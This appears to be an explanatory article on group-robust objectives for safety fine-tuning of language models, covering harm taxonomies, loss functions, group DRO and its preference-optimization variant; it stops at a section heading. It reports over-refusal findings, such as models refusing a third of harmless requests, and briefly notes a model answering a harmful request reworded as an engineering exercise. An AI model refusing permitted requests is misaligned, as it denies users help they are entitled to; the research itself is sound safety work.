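# Training on the worst harm category: group-robust objectives in safety fine-tuning

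## Why can a model that is safe on average fail on one kind of harm?

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training, when a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers train it further on examples of how to handle requests that could lead to harm. They usually aim to lower the model's average error over all of these examples, but that average can be low even when the model does badly on one kind of harm, such as self-harm or cybercrime. A group-robust objective sorts the examples by kind of harm and concentrates on whichever kind the model currently handles worst.

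### What a safety fine-tuning set contains

In its simplest form, a safety fine-tuning set pairs prompts with the answers a model should learn to give. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists about 2.27 million supervised training examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of these, 89,642, or 4%, concern safety. The safety examples come from three public collections, and the published counts are broken down only by collection, so a reader cannot tell how many examples deal with self-harm and how many with fraud.

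Some of the prompts are deliberately harmless. WildJailbreak, the largest of the three collections, includes both harmful and harmless prompts, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that models trained only on its harmful prompts became overcautious. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 32–36% of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks reduced this to 14–17%, but the rate of successful attacks on one test rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one setup and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

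The answers need not be refusals either. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI makes its examples. Every prompt belongs to a safety category, and each category has a written specification of what counts as a safe answer. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the specification, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. Each training example pairs the original prompt, without the specification, with the reasoning and answer that passed. The answer may be a full reply, a reply that stays general, or a refusal that offers alternatives.

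Sorting prompts this way requires a harm taxonomy, a list of named kinds of harm with definitions. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents one with twelve categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four cover violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, misuse of intellectual property, sexual content, self-harm and suicide, indiscriminate weapons, and specialized advice about health, money, the law or elections. The taxonomy groups the twelve into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards, and contextual hazards, whose danger depends on the situation.

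AILuminate's twelve categories are one of several ways to divide up harms. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses 44. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's twelve into seven, so that each class keeps enough training examples. The breadth of the categories matters for any method that looks for the worst one, because a broad category's score is itself an average and can hide poor performance on a narrower kind of harm. Categories can also overlap. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labels question-answer pairs with 19 harm categories and reports a correlation of 0.55 between "economic crime" and "white-collar crime", which is one reason to doubt that category labels are always right.

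### How the data becomes a loss

The loss measures how wrong the model is on each example, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it.

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce the target answer. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

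where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the target given everything before it. A loss of 0.2 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 0.82 (a geometric average). At a loss of 0.9 the figure is about 0.41.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$; in safety data the preferred one is normally the safer of the two. The method starts from a standard model of preference, which Ji and colleagues also use: the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between the two answers' rewards. Other methods train a separate model to estimate those rewards. DPO reads the reward off the language model itself, as the change in an answer's log-probability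 relative to a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before this stage of training:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given shift in probability changes the loss. When training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

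Both methods normally minimize the mean of these losses over all training examples, which is called average-loss training or empirical risk minimization. If category $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the examples and has an average loss $L_k$, training minimizes $\sum_k p_k L_k$, so each category's loss is weighted by its share of the examples.

### What the average hides

Take three categories with invented figures:

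| Category | Share of examples | Average loss | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| Hate | 15% | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| Self-harm | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| All | 100% | | 0.265 |

The mean loss of 0.265 is close to the fraud loss of 0.2. The self-harm loss is 0.9, four and a half times as high, yet self-harm contributes the least to the mean. Halving the self-harm loss would lower the mean by 0.0225, about as much as cutting the fraud loss from 0.2 to 0.172. Training can even raise the self-harm loss while improving the mean. If the fraud loss falls to 0.18 and the self-harm loss rises to 1.2, the mean still drops to 0.264.

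This arithmetic does not make failure inevitable. A model with enough capacity and training might reach a low loss on all three categories, in which case its average and worst-case losses would both be low. The problem arises when lowering the loss on one category raises it on another, when training stops early, or when a category has too few examples to generalize from. Whether any of this happens in real models is an empirical question.

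### Measuring the gaps

Evaluations mostly count behaviour, since the loss on a target answer does not show directly what the model will write. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmful response rate, which some papers call the harmful score, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can give a safe answer without refusing. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. (For agents that use tools, the comparable measure is the safe action rate, the share of risky scenarios in which the agent avoids the harmful action.)

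Studies classify answers differently. Xie and colleagues use two bins. An answer that gives substantial help counts as fulfillment even if it opens with an apology, and everything else, including nonsense, counts as refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses three bins (refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance) and measures over-refusal and harmful responses separately. Across 21 open-weight models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). On the benchmark OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates were 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, while Airavata-7B had high rates of both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. A high refusal rate in some category is therefore weak evidence of good judgment there unless someone has also checked how the model handles harmless requests.

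*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of gaps between categories. It ran 46 tests on 121 models and, for each test, subtracted each model's worst category score from its best. The gap averaged 16.8 points on the safety-alignment tests, which check how models handle harmful content. A high overall score can hide such gaps. Grok 3 scored 94.0 on safety alignment overall, but on WildGuard, one of the component tests, it scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others. Its successor closed part of that gap.

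The 16.8-point figure is an average over proprietary systems and small models, some with only 0.8 billion parameters, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest of the proprietary systems (GPT-5, Claude-4.5, Gemini 3). Chance also accounts for part of any measured gap between the best and worst categories. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories. On a test of that size, a model that refused every kind of request with probability 0.9 would still show a gap of 30 points or more about 96% of the time. Larger samples shrink this effect, but the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates still tends to overstate how much the categories differ.

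Some of the gap is deliberate. In Xie and colleagues' tests of 56 models, the average model helped with only 9–11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, whereas most models readily gave legal advice. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics, in line with OpenAI's published policy at the time. A low refusal rate in such a category reflects what the developer permits, and is a safety failure only if the developer wanted the model to refuse.

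None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing the model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. It measures how much computation it takes to extract harmful answers, not how often the model refuses. The extra training helped most with harassment, misinformation and general harm, though the misinformation result is shaky because the paper's text and chart caption are inconsistent. In other categories the improvement was small or absent, and for cybercrime and illegal activities the safety-trained model produced more harmful output per unit of computation than the original. After the extra training, reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. This is direct evidence that safety training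 can fail to improve some harm categories while improving others, but it comes from one small model and one training recipe.

Ordinary fine-tuning does sometimes raise refusal rates in every harm category. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates by category for two models that handle images and text. After supervised fine-tuning on safety data, the lowest refusal rates for harmful requests were near 86%, and most were above 95%.

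### Why one category lags

The obvious explanation is a shortage of training examples for that harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this for their own result, citing Xie and colleagues for the claim that safety fine-tuning sets cover some harms more than three times as heavily as others. But Xie and colleagues counted prompts in ten existing test sets, where self-harm was less than a third as common as fraud. The explanation may well be right, but no count of training examples supports it.

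Harmful requests from real users are spread very unevenly across categories, and the distribution depends on the source. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that harmful prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public set of chat logs, are heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. In a sample of roughly 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts that Yuan and colleagues used for testing, 67% concerned illicit activity and only 9% erotic content. A developer who built a training set from one of these sources without rebalancing it would neglect different categories than a developer who used the other.

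Some categories are also harder. Yuan and colleagues give a pair of prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse harmful requests, declined the more bluntly worded prompt but fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. Such requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or dangerous purposes, and the wording doesn't settle which applies. Most dual-use requests in the ChatGPT sample fell under illicit activity, the largest category, so a category can have many examples and still be difficult. In a controlled comparison from the same paper, two models received the same amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse or comply and the other learned to make its output both safe and helpful. The second was notably safer on dual-use requests about illicit activity.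 Since the amount of training was equal, the improvement must have come from what the examples and rewards taught.

A third possibility is that models represent different kinds of harm partly separately, so training a model to refuse fraud may not fully carry over to self-harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for parts of the representation that are specific to one category. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 11 harm categories, with 100 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts per category. For each category $c$, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the harmful and harmless prompts to get a direction $v_c$. They pooled the pairs from all categories to get a general harm direction $v_g$. They then subtracted from $v_c$ its component along $v_g$, which leaves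 a residual specific to the category.

They then added each residual to the model's activations while it processed harmless prompts. The hate and adult-content residuals made all three models much more likely to judge a harmless request as potentially harmful, while those for several other categories had little effect. The ranking of categories was nearly the same in every model (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). Effects on refusal varied more between models, and judging a request harmful did not always lead to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the rate of harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusal only 1.0% of the time, while the illegal-activity residual raised that rate by 5.1 points and caused refusal 7.1% of the time.

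So the models' representations of harm are partly shared across categories and partly specific to each. Safety training on common categories therefore plausibly carries over only partly to rare ones. This evidence is indirect, because Park and colleagues did no safety training and nobody has shown that the categories with distinctive residuals are the ones where safety lags.

The cause matters because giving a lagging category more weight is a natural remedy for scarce examples but a doubtful one for ambiguous requests, where it could teach the model to refuse more harmless ones. Three questions follow. Does focusing training on the worst category make a model safer than training on average loss? How stable are the category weights, given that the worst category can change from one update to the next? And what happens to the method when examples are labeled with the wrong category?

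## How does group distributionally robust optimization train on the worst category?

Where average-loss training weights each category's loss $L_k$ by its share of the examples, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) drops the shares and chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the largest category loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{k} L_k(\theta).$$

In machine learning, a "group" is a labeled subset of the data, and here the groups are harm categories. With the earlier example's losses of 0.2 on fraud, 0.4 on hate and 0.9 on self-harm, the objective equals 0.9, no matter how few examples concern self-harm. Lowering the self-harm loss by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.1, while lowering the fraud loss does not change it.

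Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave the method its usual form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The method needs a category label for every training example, but the trained model doesn't need one to answer requests.

### The objective as a game

Training directly on the maximum is awkward. The gradient comes from a single category at a time and switches abruptly whenever another category overtakes it. The usual way around this is to rewrite the maximum as a choice of category weights:

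$$\max_k L_k(\theta) = \max_{q \in \Delta} \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta),$$

where $\Delta$, the simplex, is the set of all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on the worst category reaches that term exactly. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on fraud, hate and self-harm, the sum is 0.61. With all the weight on self-harm it is 0.9.

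The problem is now a two-player game, $\min_\theta \max_{q\in\Delta} \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta)$. One player adjusts the model parameters $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss, and an adversary adjusts the weights $q$ to raise it. In code, the adversary is just a short list of numbers, one per category.

The word "distributionally" also makes sense in the game form, where each choice of $q$ is a possible mix of requests. A model whose worst category loss is 0.4 has an average loss of at most 0.4 on every mix of those categories. This bound is useful when the developer can't predict which harms users will ask about most. It covers only changes in the proportions, so it no longer applies if the fraud requests in deployment differ from those in the training set.

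### How the weights change

An adversary that always jumped to the worst category would bring back the abrupt switching. So the update includes a penalty for moving far from the current weights:

$$q^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{q\in\Delta}\; \sum_k q_k L_k - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{q_k^{\text{old}}}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of weights differ. The step size $\eta$ sets how cheap it is to move. To solve this, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the weights sum to one and set the derivative with respect to each $q_k$ to zero:

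$$L_k - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{q_k}{q_k^{\text{old}}} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $q_k$ gives $q_k^{\text{old}} e^{\eta L_k}$ times a constant that is the same for every category. Since the weights must sum to one, the constant is fixed, and the result is the exponentiated-gradient update:

$$q_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_k^{\text{old}}\, e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j q_j^{\text{old}}\, e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

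One training step, in batches, then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch with about equally many examples from each category.
2. Compute each category's average loss on the batch.
3. Multiply each category's weight by $e^{\eta L_k}$ and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Add up the category losses, each times its new weight, and take an ordinary gradient step on the model's parameters, treating the weights as fixed numbers.

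Sagawa and colleagues state the algorithm for one example at a time, so each step multiplies only the weight of the category drawn, then rescales all the weights. They found that the algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary training, because computing the loss and its gradient takes nearly all the time.

With equal starting weights, losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and a step size of 0.5, the three multipliers are $e^{0.1} = 1.105$, $e^{0.2} = 1.221$ and $e^{0.45} = 1.568$. Dividing each by their sum, 3.895, gives new weights of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same, the weight on self-harm, the category with the 0.9 loss, would be 0.55 after three updates, 0.68 after five and 0.90 after ten.

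In real training the losses change, because the model improves on the category with the most weight. The table continues the example, using invented losses from the second step on.

| Step | Fraud loss | Hate loss | Self-harm loss | Fraud weight | Hate weight | Self-harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
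| 3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

By step 5 hate has the highest loss, but self-harm still has the largest weight because the multipliers accumulate. If the weights start equal, each category's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times the sum of its losses so far, and that sum is 3.13 for self-harm and 2.06 for hate. If hate's loss stayed 0.03 higher than self-harm's at each step, hate would need about 36 more steps to catch up. Because the weights depend on losses over the whole run, the largest weight can stay for a while on a category that no longer has the highest loss.

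The step size in this example is large. The default is 0.01 in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing how models perform when test data differ from training data. At that setting, the first update would move the self-harm weight from 0.333 to only 0.335. A larger step size changes the weights faster but also makes them more sensitive to noise in the batch losses.

Much of the change in category weights from average-loss training happens before any update. Starting with equal weights raises the weight on self-harm from 0.05 to 0.33, and the first update adds only 0.07. Comparing group DRO with average-loss training therefore mixes the effect of weighting the categories equally with the effect of adapting the weights, unless the experiment also includes a model trained on equal shares of the categories.

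### Reweighting the loss or resampling the data

The procedure above reweights the losses by drawing equally from every category and multiplying each category's loss by its weight. A developer could instead resample, drawing each category with probability $q_k$ and leaving the losses unchanged. The two methods give the same gradient on average, up to a constant factor that the developer can offset by adjusting the learning rate.

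Resampling spends less computation on low-weight examples, but it also measures the loss on low-weight categories less often. The algorithm GDRO-EXP3, from *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022), draws one category per step and uses only that category's loss. Before updating the weights, it divides the loss by the probability of drawing that category. If self-harm has a loss of 0.9 and is drawn with probability 0.4, the update uses 2.25, and since this happens 40% of the time, the average is still 0.9. If fraud has a loss of 0.2 and is drawn with probability 0.05, the update uses 4. These estimates are correct on average, but they fluctuate a lot for rarely drawn categories.

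Resampling also repeats examples, which makes their answers easier to memorize. If 500 of 10,000 training examples concern self-harm and half the draws come from that category, training uses each self-harm example 19 times as often as each example from the other categories.

A developer who reweights has to avoid counting each category's share of the data twice. In a batch with the natural 80%, 15% and 5% split, multiplying each example's loss by its category weight (0.28 for fraud, 0.40 for self-harm) leaves fraud with about eleven times the influence of self-harm. Averaging the losses within each category first, as in step 2, prevents this. A similar error can occur in the weight update, where a common group can build up a high score just by appearing often. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this frequency bias in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement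 Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their groups are mathematics prompts sorted by difficulty, and they score each group by a running average of its mean loss.

### The soft worst group

There is a middle ground between the mean and the maximum. The soft worst-group objective for $K$ categories is

$$S_\gamma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\gamma L_k(\theta)}\right),$$

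a formula known as log-sum-exp. As $\gamma$ approaches zero it becomes the plain mean of the category losses, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches their maximum. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the category gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{\gamma L_k}$. For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9:

| $\gamma$ | Objective | Weight on self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
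| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.85 | above 0.99 |

The formula comes from almost the same derivation as the weight update, except that the penalty measures distance from equal weights rather than from the previous step's weights. The weights therefore depend only on the current losses. Panaganti and colleagues show that their exponential weights correspond to an objective of this kind. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) derives the same expression with individual examples in place of groups, for an adversary that must stay within a set KL divergence of the training data.

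*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a method for preference data, sets a hard limit on how far the adversary can move the group weights from the training shares. If the adversary may move at most 0.2 of the weight, its best choice in the running example is to change the weights from 80%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 15% and 25%. The loss on that mix is 0.405, compared with 0.265 for the ordinary average and 0.9 for the maximum. This limit suits a developer who expects the mix of requests to shift somewhat but doesn't expect every request to concern self-harm.

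### What holds at the solution

If training reaches a point where neither player can gain by changing strategy, every category with positive weight must have the maximum loss. Otherwise, the adversary could gain by shifting weight to a category with a higher loss.

Group DRO does not equalize all the losses. A solution might have losses of 0.45 on both hate and self-harm and 0.25 on fraud, with no weight on fraud. The objective does not push the fraud loss up to 0.45, but it also doesn't reward lowering it below 0.25, even if that could be done without raising the other losses. Under the soft objective, every category keeps some weight, so lowering the fraud loss still improves the objective.

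Convex losses curve upward, so any low point is the lowest point overall. For these losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting. A toy model with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 illustrates this. Its fraud loss is $w^2$, its self-harm loss is $2(1-w)^2$, and 90% of the examples are about fraud.

| Training | $w$ | Fraud loss | Self-harm loss |
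|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 90/10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
| Equal weights, 50/50 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Group DRO | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Fixed weights, 58.6/41.4 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Equal weights overcorrect here and make fraud the worst category. Fixed weights of 58.6 and 41.4 give exactly the same result as group DRO, but the number of examples isn't enough to determine them, because they depend on how the two losses trade off at the solution. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding these weights takes as much work as solving the original problem.

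If a fixed weighting can reach the same model, the adaptive weights are a way to search for good proportions. A developer who finds good proportions by trial and error would then lose nothing by leaving out the adversary.

The result can fail for neural networks because their losses are non-convex. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a weaker version: at any local minimum of the group DRO problem, some fixed weighting of the groups has zero gradient. That point may be a local maximum of the weighted loss instead of a minimum. In their counterexample, one loss is $\tanh(1+w)$ and the other is $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny extra term that keeps $w$ from growing without bound. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $w=0$, where both equal about 0.76. Their equally weighted average has a local maximum there, so ordinary training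 on that average would move away from it. At $w=2$, for example, the average is about 0.12, but the first loss is nearly 1.

Słowik and Bottou doubt that this causes much trouble in practice. They say that large networks tend to settle where the loss curves upward or is nearly flat, but that a definite statement would need more evidence. They also note that the usual weight-update algorithms would not find a solution like $w=0$ either, because those algorithms also descend on a weighted average. The counterexample is therefore a weaker argument for adaptive weights than it first appears.

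They worry more about a group on which the model does badly even when trained on that group alone. The adversary keeps adding weight to this group, so performance on the other groups gets worse while the hard group barely improves. They advise training on each group alone first, and finding out why a group is failing before turning to group DRO. They would then subtract each group's best achievable loss before comparing the groups.

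### From topics in text to groups in images

Group DRO had appeared in work on shifting class labels by 2018. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they trained on a mix of 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity rose to 43. The number of reviews was the same in both cases, so the added news caused the damage.

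They sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics. At each step, their adversary ranked the topics by past loss and gave the worst ones the most weight allowed, which was a fixed multiple of each topic's training share, typically five. Compared with ordinary training on the same mix, this reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase caused by adding news to the mix. On hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, perplexity fell by 4 points.

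One of their side experiments bears on why harm categories are useful at all. When the adversary could pick any sentences instead of whole topics, perplexity rose above 80, because the hardest sentences were mostly garbled text. Named groups keep the adversary from concentrating on junk. (Oren and colleagues also subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty.)

Picking the worst topics outright was unstable in some settings, and Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with the gradual exponentiated-gradient update. For convex losses, they proved that the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The bound on this gap grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups can require more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound applies to the parameters averaged over the run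 and does not cover neural networks.

The experiments used three datasets in which a cue usually predicts the right label but is sometimes misleading. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs. Most show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 faces are of blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each combination of label and cue is a group.

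With standard settings, group DRO substantially improved accuracy on the worst test group on only one of three datasets. It raised that accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, still far below the 97% average, but only matched average-loss training on CelebA (41.1%) and barely beat it on MultiNLI (66.4% against 65.7%). The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups, so their failures on those groups appeared only on new data. Every group's training loss, including the highest, was close to zero, so reweighting the groups had almost no effect.

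The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or greatly strengthened the penalty on large parameters, from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and to 1.0 on Waterbirds. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group while average-loss training got 21.3%. That contrast flatters group DRO, because the penalty made average-loss training much worse than it had been. A fairer comparison tunes each method separately and adds a model trained on equal numbers of examples from every group:

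| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These are accuracies on the worst group. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than that of average-loss training. On the two image datasets, equal sampling accounts for most of the gain, and the adaptive weights add 3 to 6 points. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, while group DRO raised it by 11 points. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues later argued for the simpler method in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021).

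Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalized poorly. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss, where $n_k$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land, and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Because the added term doesn't depend on the model, it would have no effect when training on the average loss, but it can change which group has the highest loss when training on the worst group. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%.

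All of this evidence comes from outside safety. Whether vanishing training loss carries over to safety fine-tuning probably depends on the loss function. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss tends to stay above zero unless the model memorizes the examples, because there are many good ways to word an answer. In DPO, the loss can approach zero once the model clearly separates the safe answer from the unsafe one in every pair.

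### An early test in content moderation

*WILDS* includes a dataset closer to safety, CivilComments, with 450,000 comments on online articles. A small language model called DistilBERT classifies each comment as toxic or not. Such classifiers tend to flag harmless comments because they mention a group such as Muslims or Black people. *WILDS* therefore scores a model by its lowest accuracy over 16 groups, which are the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. This is safety data, but the groups are not harm categories and the model only classifies text.

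The 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, but standard group DRO requires non-overlapping groups. The experiments therefore used simpler groups for training, either two (toxic and non-toxic comments) or four (the same two, each split by whether the comment mentions Black identity).

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 92.2% | 56.0% |
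| Equal sampling, two groups | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, two groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling, four groups | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO, four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Both methods beat average-loss training by at least 10 points. With two groups, the adaptive weights did no better than equal sampling. With four, they did 3.8 points better, but results varied by about 2 points between training runs, and 70.0% is hardly better than the two-group result. Adding the Black-identity groups helped slightly on comments that mention Black people but hurt performance on others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Group DRO protects only the groups it trains on, and none of these models trained on the 16 groups used to compute the score. A model trained on a finer division into 512 groups, one for every combination of the toxicity label and the eight identities, performed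 about the same.

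## How is the worst-category objective built into preference optimization and reinforcement learning?

The models in those experiments learned to predict a fixed target, such as the label of a photograph or the next word of a review. Safety fine-tuning often also trains on pairs of better and worse answers, or on the model's own responses, scored by a reward function. Group DRO can be applied to both by comparing categories on their average DPO loss for pairs, or on their average reward for the model's own responses. The papers that introduced these methods tested them on countries, clusters of similar texts and simulated users, not on harm categories.

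### The worst-group DPO loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined group DRO with DPO. They were mainly thinking of groups of people, such as nationalities or company teams, whose preferences an average would override. Their objective, group robust DPO or GR-DPO, is

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta), \qquad L_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \ell_{\text{DPO}}\big(x_k^{(i)}, y_w^{(i)}, y_l^{(i)}\big),$$

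where $N_k$ is the number of pairs in group $k$ and $x_k$ is the prompt with the group's identity added to it, as an index or a phrase. Otherwise the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. (The paper abbreviates its wider method GRPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method that comes up later, has the same abbreviation.)

Every DPO pair starts with a loss of $\log 2$, so the groups' initial losses are equal no matter how unsafe the model is on some of them. Lasting differences between the group weights appear only when the model learns some groups' pairs faster than others.

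The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a group with probability equal to its share of the data, $N_k/N$, and then draw one pair from that group.
2. Compute the pair's DPO loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight $q_k$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with the pair's gradient multiplied by $q_k N/N_k$.
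5. If the parameters have left the allowed region, move them back to its nearest point.

Steps 2 and 3 are the exponentiated-gradient update. The factor $N/N_k$ divides by the probability of drawing the group, the same correction that GDRO-EXP3 uses.

This correction can make single updates very large. Suppose the three categories start with equal weights and self-harm has 5% of the pairs, which makes its factor 20. With a step size of 0.5, the value used in the paper's synthetic experiments, the first self-harm pair would multiply that category's weight by $e^{0.5 \times 20 \times 0.693}$, or about 1,024, and raise it from 0.333 to 0.998. With a step size of 0.01, it would rise only to 0.365. The synthetic experiments avoided the problem because their smallest group had 20% of the data.

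In step 4, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is close to one for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and close to zero for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Ordinary DPO therefore already concentrates on difficult pairs, and GR-DPO adds a second multiplier for difficult groups. An implementer should check the sign of the loss. The text around the algorithm drops the minus sign from the DPO loss, although a later proof has it, and without it the weights would move toward the group with the lowest loss.

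### When the algorithm provably converges

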